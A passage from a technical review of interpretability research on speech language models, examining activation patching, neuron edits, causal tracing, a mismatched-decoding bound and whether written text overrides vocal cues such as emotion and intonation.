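y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first hidden value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third transmits the number from the input to the output.

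Subspace patching replaces just the part of a hidden state that lies along a chosen direction. Take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two values and leaves out the third. Patching from an input x′ into a run on x gives

h = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The edit changes the answer exactly as if v contained the number that the network uses. In fact, it takes the variation in the ignored value and transfers it to the value that is normally zero.

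Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a text model. Each sentence in the task introduced two people, such as Mary and John, and stopped just as John was giving something to someone, so the correct completion was the other name, "Mary". They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell when they patched that direction. A drop of more than 100 percent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

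| What they patched | One feed-forward block in layer 8 | Hidden state after layer 8, last position |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, editing one direction has a large effect, but replacing the whole block has none of the intended effect. Most of the direction's effect disappears after removing the part that the block's output weights map to zero. In the hidden state at the last position, all three edits have similar effects. The part removed there is the part that three attention heads known to matter for the task cannot read.

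Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They see it as a normal feature of how networks spread information over many values. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases. Finally, they show that the test can reject a faithful direction. In the tiny network, the third hidden value clearly passes the number along, but removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves only 20 percent of the patch's effect.

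That calculation does not rescale the shortened direction. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching requires, restores the full effect. But it does the same for the misleading direction, because the network has a single output and both directions shorten to the same line. So in this example, the test cannot distinguish a faithful direction from a misleading one, with or without rescaling. The comparison with a patch of the whole component, in the last row of the table, does not depend on this test.

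Peng and Nuchged's patching avoids the problem because it replaces the entire hidden state at the last position. Makelov and colleagues also consider the hidden state less prone to the problem, because any information passing from earlier to later layers at the same position must go through it. Injection and sparse edits, however, act along chosen directions, and with a large α they could activate something that normal speech does not.

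A faithful patch can still mislead if one assumes that its effect stays the same under other conditions. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a component A that feeds a component B. Patching A lets B recompute its value, while patching B leaves A unchanged. Neither experiment shows what B contributes once A has changed. Measuring that requires setting B to a chosen value while A is changed. They ran this test on two connected attention heads in GPT-2 Small, and changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.6 percent. The assumption can therefore hold, but it needs to be checked. The speech experiments change the last position while keeping the recipient's audio positions fixed. The last position's effect might differ if the audio positions changed too.

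### Boosting the neurons for one emotion

Switching off neurons tests whether a model uses a feature more directly than injecting the feature does, because it removes something the unedited model has. Zhao and colleagues measured selective losses of 12 to 15 percentage points, which are therefore some evidence of use, although the neurons may respond to emotional words as well as to the voice.

Zhao and colleagues also amplified the neurons they had switched off, multiplying their activity by 1 + α. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

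| Model | Clips with the boosted emotion | Clips with other emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | +2.7 | −0.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | +1.9 | −0.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | +3.4 | −0.7 |

Boosting random neurons changed accuracy by at most .2 points. Boosting an emotion's neurons raises accuracy on that emotion, but by much less than switching them off lowers it, and accuracy on the other emotions falls. With five equally common emotions, Qwen2.5-Omni would gain 2.7 points on one and lose .6 on each of the other four, so its overall accuracy would rise by less than .1 point. The other two models would have similar results. Boosting thus makes a model name the emotion more often, as moving a threshold would, without making it much better at recognizing emotions.

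An edit meant to raise accuracy cannot depend on the correct emotion being known in advance. Zhao and colleagues tried three such edits: boosting the neurons for the model's first answer, boosting all emotions' neurons in proportion to the evidence for each, and boosting all of them equally. The results were mixed. Equal boosting raised Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on one corpus from 59.5 to 61.6 percent but lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy on MELD from 57.4 to 53.2 percent.

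The neurons cluster in the first of 28 decoder layers, in layers 6 to 8 and in layers 19 to 22. Neurons that only favored a particular answer word would more likely sit near the output. Neurons selected on one corpus also often affected the same emotion in another, least reliably for neutral speech. Both findings make it somewhat more plausible that the models process emotion itself.

### Restoring the sound after silence

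The edits at the last position leave open how a feature gets there from the audio. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, traced this route in DeSTA2, DeSTA2.5-Audio, Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral, another speech LLM. The models had to name the animal, emotion, gender or language in a recording, with prompts ending in phrases such as "The speaker's gender is". Each test needed three runs:

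1. In the clean run, the model hears the recording and gives the correct answer the probability P_clean.
2. In the corrupted run, silence replaces the recording, and the probability is P_corrupted.
3. In the patched run, the model hears silence, but some hidden states at text positions come from the clean run. The probability is P_patched.

The recovery rate, which is unrelated to Peng and Nuchged's recovery, is

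RR = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

The score is 1 if the patched states restore the original probability and 0 if they have no effect. Chen and colleagues kept only the recordings that the model classified correctly with sound and incorrectly with silence, so their results describe how sound reaches the answer when the model succeeds, not why it fails.

When all the text positions were patched at one layer, the depth needed for recovery differed between models. In the two DeSTA models, the recovery rate rose gradually and leveled off after layer 15 for most attributes. In the two Qwen models, it stayed near zero through the early layers and rose sharply between about layers 18 and 31. Voxtral reached its maximum earliest for emotion and gender. Among single positions, patching the last one had the largest effect in every model. Patching the answer options named in the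 prompt, such as "male, female", also had some effect in the middle layers for certain attributes.

The recovery rate is always high at the last position of a late layer because the output comes from there, so only the depth at which the recovery curve rises is informative. In Qwen2-Audio, it rises late. This agrees with the logit-lens results from *AudioLens*, where emotion appeared at the answer position only near the end of the decoder.

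The rise may look more abrupt than it is, because the recovery rate uses probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to an answer's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A gradual build-up of evidence can therefore look like a sudden jump. Repeating the analysis with log-odds would show how much of the contrast between the Qwen and DeSTA models remains.

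Chen and colleagues infer that the Qwen models process text and sound independently in their early layers, and suggest saving computation by treating those layers as text processors. But the experiment shows only that the text positions have not yet received the information they need. The audio positions may still be doing necessary processing in those layers. In Qwen2-Audio, for instance, Billa's probes recognized spoken words about twice as well at layer 16 as at the projector.

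Patching clean states into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether those states are sufficient to restore an answer, not whether they are necessary. If the words and the voice both convey sadness, restoring either might bring back the answer "sad", even though the model could have given that answer from the other alone. Replacing the recording with silence also removes the words along with the voice, so a patched state may restore the answer by restoring what the speaker said. For emotion, it would be better to replace the recording with the same sentence in a different tone, as Peng and Nuchged did, and patch at successive layers from the first to the last. The layer at which the log-odds begin to follow the donor's tone would show where the text positions pick up the speaker's tone and not just the words.

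## Is the language model unable to read the feature?

Billa's *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* traces the utilization gap to the decoder's training. A decoder that learned from text scores answers in a way that suits vectors derived from text. Vectors derived from speech vary along other directions, so the decoder may get little of the information that a probe trained on speech recovers easily. Billa calls this shortfall the accessibility gap. The account fits several findings about Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, but neither its mathematics nor its experiments show that these models' decoders cannot read emotion or intonation.

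### Information under a fixed scoring rule

The idea comes from communication engineering. A receiver decodes a noisy signal best when it uses the correct probability for each kind of error. If it uses the wrong probabilities, it recovers information at a lower rate, as *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (2015) explains. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (Scarlett, Guillén i Fàbregas and colleagues, 2020) surveys what engineers can still achieve when they cannot change such a receiver and can only choose the code for the messages.

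A standard measure in this field is generalized mutual information (GMI). Let Z stand for the vectors that the decoder receives from a recording, Y for the correct answer, and q(Y|Z) for the probability that the decoder gives that answer. Then

GMI = sup_{s≥0} E[log₂ (q(Y|Z)^s / E_{Z′}[q(Y|Z′)^s])]

where Z′ comes from a recording drawn at random and "sup" means the highest value over all s. The GMI is high if the correct answer gets a higher probability with its own recording than with other recordings. The exponent s rescales the decoder's log-probabilities without changing which candidate scores highest. If the decoder's probabilities are the true ones, the GMI equals the mutual information I(Z;Y).

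A decoder can have a high GMI and still misclassify every question. Suppose half the recordings are questions, and a model gives the answer "question" a probability of 2 percent for spoken questions and 0.002 percent for statements, so it always answers "statement". Each answer is still more probable with the right kind of recording than with the wrong kind, and as s grows, the GMI approaches 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common answers. Peng and Nuchged's patching results suggest that DeSTA2.5-Audio is roughly like this model, so its wrong answers are not evidence that its decoder lacks access to intonation.

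In the theory, the GMI is a lower bound on the achievable rate, but Billa treats it as a ceiling that no decoder can exceed, and a survey, *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), repeats this reading. Scarlett and colleagues present the GMI as a rate that randomly generated codes achieve. Billa's theorem states that random codes of this kind cannot exceed the GMI, but other codes can. In one example from Scarlett and colleagues, the best GMI is .585 bits per channel use, while codes that use each symbol a fixed number of times reach .599. In a speech LLM, the projector is the closest equivalent to a code, because developers can train it to suit a fixed decoder. The theory leaves open whether a better projector would give the same decoder access to more information.

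### The bound and its proof

Billa's main theorem limits how much the GMI can differ between speech and text. It uses three quantities:

- The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the speech vectors to make their distribution match that of the text vectors. If the speech vectors lie at 0 and 2 on a line and the text vectors at 3 and 5, W₁ is 3.
- The Lipschitz constant L is the steepest rate at which the decoder's log-probability for an answer changes as its input moves, so |log q(y|z) − log q(y|z′)| ≤ L‖z − z′‖.
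- The diameter D is the largest distance between any two vectors in the region that contains both speech and text.

The bound is

|GMI_speech − GMI_text| ≤ (1 + e^{LD}) · L · W₁

Here W₁ compares speech and text vectors that have the same prompt and the same correct answer, averaged over prompts and answers.

For the proof, fix a prompt and an answer, set s to 1, and write ℓ(z) for the natural logarithm of the answer's probability. The GMI is then the average of ℓ(Z) minus the logarithm of the average of e^{ℓ(Z′)}. Pair each speech vector with a text vector so that the average distance within pairs is W₁. Within a pair, ℓ differs by at most L times the distance, so the average of ℓ(Z) changes by at most L·W₁. Let ℓ_min and ℓ_max be the lowest and highest values of ℓ in the region. The slope of e^ℓ is at most L·e^{ℓ_max}, so the average of e^{ℓ(Z′)} changes by at most L·e^{ℓ_max}·W₁. That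 average is never below e^{ℓ_min}, so its logarithm changes by at most e^{ℓ_max − ℓ_min}·L·W₁. Since ℓ_max − ℓ_min is at most LD, adding the two limits gives the bound.

Billa's proof mistakenly draws Z and Z′ from the same set, the vectors that share a prompt and a correct answer. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so this version of the GMI can never be positive and cannot measure information. The bound still holds, with s fixed at 1, if Z′ comes from recordings with any answer, as in the standard definition.

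A companion theorem concerns linear probes. When the input changes from text to speech, a probe's average log-probability changes by at most L_h·W₁, where L_h is the probe's Lipschitz constant. Billa estimates that L is about 30 times L_h and infers that the same shift affects a probe little and the decoder a great deal. But the theorems give only upper limits, and a higher limit does not imply a larger effect. The theorem also assumes that one probe is fitted once and applied to both text and speech. Billa trained the speech probes on labeled speech, so they were not subject to this shift, and that training alone could produce a gap regardless of the distance between speech and text.

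### What the bound leaves open

The theorem limits how far accessible information can change, but it does not show that the information falls. For example, suppose a decoder's scores depend only on the first coordinate of its input, and the speech vectors differ from the text vectors only in the second coordinate, by 100. W₁ is then 100 and the bound is very large, but the decoder gets exactly as much information from speech as from text.

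For speech-specific features, moving speech vectors closer to text vectors can reduce the information the decoder can use. Billa's text baselines process plain transcripts. The transcript "he is on the lilo" is the same for the question and the statement, so the decoder's GMI for intonation from text is zero. The bound therefore keeps its GMI from speech within a certain distance of zero. If a better projector moved the speech vectors closer to the transcript's, this limit would tighten, and at W₁ = 0 the decoder could tell nothing about intonation. Closeness to text can help only if the text states the feature, as when Peng and Nuchged added "(asking a question)" to the transcript.

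The bound is also far too large to constrain anything. For Ultravox on LibriSpeech, Billa measured L = 9.08, D = 10.3 and W₁ = 17.8, which puts the bound above 10⁴² nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Billa's definition sets a minimum probability of one divided by the vocabulary size, so with Ultravox's roughly 128,000 tokens the GMI cannot change by more than about 24 nats. Billa acknowledges that the exponential factor makes the bound vacuous and gives a tighter version with a factor of between about 20 and 1,100. Even with a factor of about 20, the bound is 3,200 nats for Ultravox and 268 for LLaVA, the vision-language model with the smallest bound.

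The measurements do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions either. If D is the largest distance between any two vectors in the region, the average distance W₁ cannot exceed D, but the measured W₁ does so in four of the five models. The true diameter in those models must be larger than the measured D, which would make the bound even looser.

Billa defends the bound as a way to rank models, with a larger L·W₁ predicting a larger loss. The table compares this product with the change in probe accuracy between the projector and the decoder's last layer. The two Prismatic models are vision-language models that differ in their encoders.

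| Model | L | W₁ | L·W₁ | Feature | Change in probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | 9.08 | 17.8 | 162 | speaker | −8% |
| Prismatic with SigLIP | 1.12 | 47.9 | 53.7 | object category | +2% |
| Prismatic with DINOv2 | 0.40 | 50.4 | 20.2 | object category | 0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.49 | 38.9 | 19.1 | speaker | −39% |
| LLaVA | 0.29 | 46.3 | 13.4 | object category | +5% |

The 39 percent loss is Qwen2-Audio's, although Billa's text attributes it to Ultravox. Ultravox therefore has the largest product but not the largest loss, so the product ranks the two speech models in the wrong order. Qwen2-Audio also has nearly the same product as the DINOv2 model, which loses nothing. Over all five models, the rank correlation between product and loss is only .3. On CREMA-D the speech models' losses are similar, but Billa gives no W₁ for that corpus.

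Even a perfect ranking would not have tested the theory. The bound concerns what the decoder can access, while the last column shows what a new probe can recover, and Billa's argument is that these two differ.

### Directions along which text hardly varies

Billa's more informative experiments do not depend on the bound. They start from the directions along which the projector's output varies most across speech inputs. For each such direction u_k, Billa computes an alignment score,

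ρ_k = (u_kᵀ Σ_T u_k) / λ_k

where Σ_T is the covariance matrix of the text vectors and λ_k is the variance of the speech vectors along u_k. The score is the text variance in that direction divided by the speech variance. If speech has a variance of 20 along a direction and text has .02, the score is .001. If speech has 2 and text has 3, it is 1.5. Billa calls a direction modality-specific if its score is below .5, on the reasoning that the decoder has had little practice with variation of that kind.

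In both speech models, a few modality-specific directions account for most of the variance. Ultravox's leading direction has a score of .001, and 11 of its top 100 directions are modality-specific and account for 63.6 percent of the variance. Qwen2-Audio has only five, but they account for 97.6 percent. By the last layer of Ultravox's decoder, the modality-specific share falls below 1 percent, because the decoder amplifies the variance in the text-aligned directions about 150 times and leaves the rest unchanged. Billa describes the non-text information as drowned out rather than destroyed.

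A low score does not by itself mean that the decoder cannot use a direction. If speech vectors were ten times as long as text vectors but otherwise identical, every score would be .01. The decoder rescales vectors before each layer's computations, so the difference in length might not matter. One of Billa's own models, LLaVA, is a counterexample. Its encoder learned from images paired with text, and Billa classes it as text-aligned, but its leading direction has a score of .013 and 71.9 percent of its variance is modality-specific, more than in Ultravox. Yet probe accuracy rises through its decoder for every feature that Billa tested.

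Billa also measured how strongly the decoder's loss responds to a small change along each direction. The average response was almost the same for text-aligned and modality-specific directions (a ratio of .94), so the decoder does respond to directions along which text hardly varies. Billa tested separately whether this response is useful, by removing those directions.

### Removing the non-text directions

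The edit subtracts from each vector z at the projector's output its component along every direction in a chosen set S:

z′ = z − Σ_{k∈S} (z·u_k) u_k

Unlike LEACE, this method needs no labels, because Billa selects directions by their alignment scores, not by what they encode. As controls, Billa removed the same number of text-aligned directions and the same number of random ones. Each result is the change in the decoder's loss on 200 samples, so a negative number means better predictions.

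| Model | Directions removed | Number | Share of variance | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | modality-specific | 11 | 63.6% | −1.4% |
| | text-aligned | 11 | 29.4% | −0.3% |
| | random | 11 | 2.8% | +0.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | modality-specific | 5 | 97.6% | −0.1% |
| | text-aligned | 5 | 1.8% | +1.0% |
| | random | 5 | 0.1% | +0.2% |

In Qwen2-Audio, deleting nearly all the variation in the decoder's audio input did no harm, but deleting five directions that held less than 2 percent of that variation did. The amount of variation along a direction is evidently a poor guide to how much the decoder depends on it.

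Billa concludes that the modality-specific directions harm the decoder. The improvements from removing them are statistically clear but small. If the loss were 2 nats per token, a 1.4 percent reduction would raise the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5 to 13.9 percent, and a 0.1 percent reduction would barely change it. In Ultravox, removing text-aligned directions also improved the loss slightly, so the benefit is not unique to non-text directions. Removing a direction deletes both the average value along it and the variation around that average. The decoder may have benefited only from losing a constant offset between speech and text, in which case the variation was harmless. Setting each component to its average instead of to zero would separate the two effects.

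The decoder's target text matters more, because the loss is a cross-entropy on target tokens. Billa's account of the experiment does not name the target text. It probably came from a text-centric task such as transcription or captioning, because the theorem assumes that speech and text come with the same prompts and targets, and Billa says that this holds for such tasks. If the target is the transcript of an angry sentence, the anger is irrelevant to the loss. A decoder that could name the emotion perfectly when asked might still predict the transcript better without the emotion information. The ablation therefore suggests that the decoder doesn't need these directions to predict words, but it is weak evidence about whether the decoder uses them to answer questions about the voice.

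It is also unclear whether the deleted directions contain the emotion. Billa did not select them for emotion, which can survive in a form closely tied to text. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) describes a system that represents speech through selected text tokens. A probe given only how often each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens occurred in a recording identified the speaker's emotion with 63.3 percent accuracy. A probe given averaged Whisper states reached 57.6 percent, and always choosing the most common label gave 23.7 percent. The test recordings came from new speakers, and the selected tokens were almost never emotion words. A decoder restricted to text-like directions could therefore still receive information about emotion.

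Two additions would make the ablation relevant to the utilization gap. One is to train new emotion probes on the edited vectors to see whether the edit removed the emotion information. The other is to ask the model about the emotion in recordings with matched wording, such as those in CREMA-D, and measure the probability of the correct answer before and after the edit. If the probability fell, the model had been using the directions that Billa describes as harmful.

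The two Prismatic models share a decoder, a projector design and a training procedure, but their encoders differ. DINOv2 learned from images alone, and SigLIP from images paired with text. Removing the DINOv2 model's 53 modality-specific directions lowered its loss by 11.1 percent, though removing 53 random ones also lowered it by 5.1 percent. In the SigLIP model, every removal changed the loss by less than 1 percent. Billa concludes that the bottleneck is the decoder's scoring rule and not the encoder. But this comparison varies the encoder and keeps the decoder's design fixed, so it shows only that the encoder makes a difference. Isolating the scoring rule would require comparing different decoders with the same encoder.

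### What fits the account and what would refute it

The account explains why models do much better when given the same information as text, as Audio Flamingo 3 did with the emotions in ESD. It also explains why words become easier to decode inside the decoder while speaker identity becomes harder, and why better probe scores need not lead to better answers. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) similarly found that probes recovered voice features at ceiling accuracy from the language model's input, but that the model still followed the words.

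Text-only models have similar gaps between what they encode and what they use, so a mismatch between speech and text is not required to produce them. For example, in "Mary promised John to leave", Mary is the one who will leave, although "John" is the nearer noun. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports that probes recover such relations from language models' hidden states up to the last layers, but that the models' answers are much less accurate. The answers follow the pattern that picking the nearest noun would produce. These models receive the kind of input they were trained on, so something other than unfamiliar vectors must cause their errors, and the same cause could also affect speech LLMs.

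Some of the evidence on speech suggests that the decoder can read the voice at least partly. Using a logit lens, Peng and Nuchged showed that late hidden states in several models already favor the right answer words, so the decoder has converted the sound into directions that its output layer can read. On VESUS, the sound brought DeSTA2.5-Audio more than halfway from its transcript score to its score with written labels, even though its language model is frozen. Billa argues that no projector can make a decoder sensitive to directions it has never encountered. That may be true, but a projector can also deliver emotion along directions that the decoder is already sensitive to.

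For the same reason, Billa goes too far in concluding, partly from fine-tuning Ultravox to name emotions, that the remedy lies in the training objective and not in the encoder. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) introduces TextPro-SLM, which gives a language model text-like input plus a single vector for prosody. It recognized emotion, gender, age and accent better than the speech models it was compared with. Its scores fell substantially without training on such tasks, so the form of the input and the training both seem to matter.

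A direct test would compare what goes into the decoder with the scores that come out. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) sets out the logic for a model's last hidden state R, the scores S of the candidate answers and the top-scoring answer Ŷ. With H for the uncertainty that remains about the correct answer Y,

H(Y|R) ≤ H(Y|S) ≤ H(Y|Ŷ)

Comparing a probe with the model's answer measures the overall gap between them, but doesn't show whether the information is missing from the candidate scores or lost only when the highest one is chosen. To test this, one could fit a classifier to the scores and compare its predictions with those of a probe at the projector. If the scores predicted emotion as well as the projector's output did, the decoder would have passed on everything the probe could find, and Billa's account would fail for that model and feature. If the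 probe did better, information would seem to be lost between the projector and the scores, though a mismatch with text might not be the cause.

To test the effect of distance separately, one could train several projectors for the same frozen decoder. Probes should recover emotion equally well from each projector's outputs, but the outputs should lie at different distances from text that states the emotion. If the account is correct, the decoder's answers should improve as the distance shrinks.

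Reversed speech provides a rough version of this test. It contains no intelligible words, so its vectors are presumably less like text than those of normal speech, and the decoder should get even less from them. But when Pang and colleagues reversed the VoxParadox recordings, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy rose from below chance to above it. Its decoder could evidently read some features of the voice when no words contradicted them.

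## Do the words suppress the sound?

When a speaker's words point to one answer and the voice to another, most speech LLMs answer from the words. The decoder may be able to read the voice, but the words override it. Under Billa's theory of a mismatched decoder, the decoder instead has little access to the voice. Removing the words should help the model answer from the voice under the first explanation, but not under the second.

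In Qwen2-Audio, blocking a false written claim about the speaker's emotion restores many answers that fit the voice, so the decoder can use at least some of the emotion in the audio. It is less clear that words suppress this emotion when nothing contradicts the voice.

### Two kinds of conflict

A written prompt can contradict a recording, for example when a user supplies a faulty transcript with the audio. The conflict can also lie within the recording, as when someone says something sad in a cheerful voice. *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026) warns that mechanisms found in the first kind of conflict may not carry over to the second.

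*DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the two kinds separately. In one condition, the spoken words contradict the voice. In another, the recording contains no conflict, but the prompt describes the voice falsely. A third condition combines both. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the voice. Random guessing among the four emotions would give 25 percent.

| | Emotion: spoken words | Emotion: prompt | Emotion: both | Age and gender: spoken words | Age and gender: prompt | Age and gender: both |
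|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 37.9 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.0 | 25.9 | 0.1 | 71.1 | 47.8 | 32.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 66.4 | 8.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.1 | 22.2 | 3.0 | 32.8 | 19.4 | 22.0 |

For age and gender, a false prompt misled all four models more than false spoken words did. For emotion, false spoken words misled three of the four models more than a false prompt did. The emotion results are less reliable, because human listeners identified the intended emotion in only 51.7 percent of the clips they checked, compared with 100 percent for age and gender. Xiong and colleagues also describe the words in the prompt-condition clips inconsistently, sometimes as matching the voice and sometimes as neutral. If the words matched, the models could have gotten some of their correct answers from the words instead of the voice.

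Xiong and colleagues conclude that models detect the voice but do not rely on it. They base this on a score for sensitivity to sound, which measures how often an answer's rating (correct, misled or other) changes between a clip whose words match the voice and one whose words contradict it. However, a model that ignored the voice and always answered from the words would get the highest possible score, because it would be correct on the matching clip and misled on the contradictory one.

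### ALME and the text dominance ratio

The largest test of written text against speech is ALME, which Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, built from 57,602 items in eight languages. Each item pairs a natural recording with a transcript in which Billa changed one number, adjective, time or negation. If the speaker says "three cats", the transcript might say "five cats", and the model has to choose between "three" and "five". The prompt warns that the transcript may be incorrect and asks for an answer based on the audio. The text dominance ratio is

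TDR = text answers / (text answers + audio answers)

| Model | TDR | Errors with audio alone | TDR with a transcript in place of the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.6% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| Ultravox | 48.8% | 17.8% | – |
| Qwen2-Audio | 63.2% | 22.1% | – |

The errors with audio alone matter because a model that mishears "three" will pick the other option, which counts as following the text. All four ratios are well above the audio-alone error rates. For the last column, Billa replaced the recording with Whisper's transcript of it, so the model had to choose between two conflicting texts. Gemini then followed the wrong text only 1.6 percent of the time.

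This comparison slightly favors the transcript, because Billa excluded, from the transcript condition only, 3,855 items on which Whisper got the crucial word wrong. Even if Gemini had followed the text on all of those items, its ratio on the remaining recordings would be 10.6 percent, so most of the gap is real. Billa's interpretation, which falls between the two explanations, is that the models can understand the speech but can use text more easily when speech and text conflict.

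The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On the English and Japanese items, Gemini's ratio was 19.0 percent with the standard warning and 3.8 percent when Billa described the transcript as deliberately corrupted. Gemini evidently could have answered from the audio in most cases where it followed the text. Requiring it to transcribe the recording before answering raised the ratio to 33.0 percent.

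Billa also trained Ultravox on a mixture of conflicting and matching items. Training only the projector raised its ratio from 49.4 to 75.9 percent, while training the language model lowered it to 25.5 percent. Billa infers that the choice between sources depends more on the language model than on the audio input. But both kinds of training reduced accuracy with audio alone to about 55 percent, barely better than guessing. The model with the trained language model therefore probably could not have answered three quarters of the conflict items by listening. It may instead have learned to pick whichever option contradicts the transcript when the prompt includes a warning about errors, which only the conflict items in the test have.

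Newer models have overtaken all four of these, but some still show this tendency. Xiong and colleagues found it in both Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Omni. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Audex, a 30-billion-parameter model from 2026, followed a false written claim about the speaker's emotion 98.7 percent of the time.

### Removing the text circuit

ALME shows which source a model follows but not what happens inside the model. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) investigated this in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, using ALME sentences read by a speech synthesizer. They looked for circuits, which are subsets of a model's neurons and attention heads that are enough to do a task. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another. The experiment had four steps.

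1. Give the model only a text, such as "Closed stations are shown in normal font", and then a version with "Open" instead of "Closed".
2. Estimate how much each component contributes to the difference between the two answers.
3. Keep the components with the largest contributions and replace the activity of all the others with their activity on the altered text. The text circuit is the smallest set that preserves more than 80 percent of the effect.
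4. Give the model a recording and a transcript that conflict, replace the text circuit's activity at the transcript's positions with its average, and count how often the model picks the answer that fits the audio.

Step 2 uses an approximation, because patching every component separately would take too long. A component's score is

(a_clean − a_altered) · (1/K) Σ_k ∇F(e_k)

where a is the component's activity, F is the difference between the scores of the two answers, ∇F is its gradient with respect to a, and the e_k are K = 5 inputs spaced between the altered text and the original. The text circuit contained 20 percent of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10 percent in Ultravox. Cho and colleagues found an audio circuit in the same way. The table gives the percentage of answers that fit the audio, averaged over the four kinds of changed word.

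| Circuit removed | Qwen2-Audio | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 28.3 |
| Text | 78.3 | 90.3 |
| Audio | 21.8 | 2.8 |
| Both | 48.8 | 39.5 |

In ALME, without the text circuit, both models answered from the audio at least as often as they answered correctly when given only audio, so the transcript had not erased the spoken words. The experiment covers only what speakers said, and Cho and colleagues leave emotion, prosody and speaker identity to future work. They also didn't tell the models in the prompt which source to trust, so following the transcript is not a mistake in this test.

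### Outweighed or suppressed

Removing the text circuit would restore the audio's answer whether the text suppressed the audio or only outweighed it, so Cho and colleagues' result does not establish their conclusion that the text circuit "actively suppresses" the audio. Suppose the audio adds 2 to the log-odds of its own answer and the text subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the model follows the text. Without the text, the total is 2 and the model follows the audio. The audio contributes 2 in both cases, so the text outweighs it without suppressing it. If the text suppressed the audio, the audio's contribution would shrink whenever the text was present, say from 2 to 0.5.

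To distinguish them, one would have to change the sound while keeping the text fixed and measure how far the log-odds move.

| Explanation | Effect of changing the sound, no competing text | Effect of changing the sound, competing text |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder cannot read the sound | small | small |
| Text outweighs the sound | large | equally large, even if the answer stays the same |
| Text suppresses the sound | large | small |

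DeSTA2.5-Audio's response to intonation looks like the second case. Peng and Nuchged's patching suggests that the model's log-odds of "question" differ by about 7 between the two versions of "He is on the lilo", but the model always answers "statement". The sentence has the word order of a statement, so the words favor that answer.

Cho and colleagues also tried to strengthen the audio by back-patching. They saved the hidden states at the audio positions in a late layer, then wrote them into an early layer during a second run. Averaged over eight languages, the share of answers that fit the audio rose from 30 to 46 percent in Qwen2-Audio and from 41 to 48 percent in Ultravox. An edit that made the answers more random would also move these shares toward 50 percent. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy stayed at 92 percent when text and audio agreed, but a little randomness would lower accuracy less there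 because both sources favor the same answer. The Qwen3-Omni result is better evidence because its share on English items rose from 48 to 64 percent, and randomness cannot explain a rise past 50 percent.

However, the benefit depends on the choice of layers and the type of recording. Cho and colleagues chose the best layers separately for each language and type of item. With one fixed pair of layers, Qwen2-Audio gained 6 points on average but lost 4 in English. With natural recordings, Ultravox gained only 2 points.

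*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* reports a failed replication in which back-patching raised the share of correct answers from 20.7 to 21.3 percent on 300 English items, correcting 14 answers and making 12 correct ones wrong. The paper compares this with a published gain of 16 points, which is the average over eight languages. The published gain for English is 10 points, still well outside the replication's confidence interval of −2.7 to +4.0. The replication used a different speech synthesizer, which may explain the difference.

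### Blocking a false claim about the voice

The same study also examined conflicts between written text and the voice, which makes it more relevant to the utilization gap. A typical item pairs a happy recording with a prompt containing a claim that the speaker is angry and a warning that the description may not match the audio. The internal analysis covers only Qwen2-Audio. Probes recovered the speaker's gender perfectly. With no written claim, the model itself identified gender correctly 98.7 percent of the time and emotion 54.1 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing emotion at random.

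The researchers first tried to give the audio more influence by multiplying its hidden states. Factors of up to 3 did not help, and a factor of 5 ruined the model's performance. This is only weak evidence that the audio's strength is irrelevant, because the decoder rescales its vectors, which cancels much of the change.

Next they weakened the text's influence by blocking attention from chosen positions to the false claim. Blocking it only from the position where a multiple-choice answer begins had no effect, even at all 32 layers. The model still followed the claim 98 percent of the time. Information from the claim had probably already spread to the words of the question, which the answer position could still attend to.

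Blocking attention to the claim in layers 10 to 21 worked when the model described the speaker in its own words and the block applied to every generated token. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that contained each label.

| Layers blocked | Emotion: false label | Emotion: true label | Gender: false label | Gender: true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Late layers | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3.3 |
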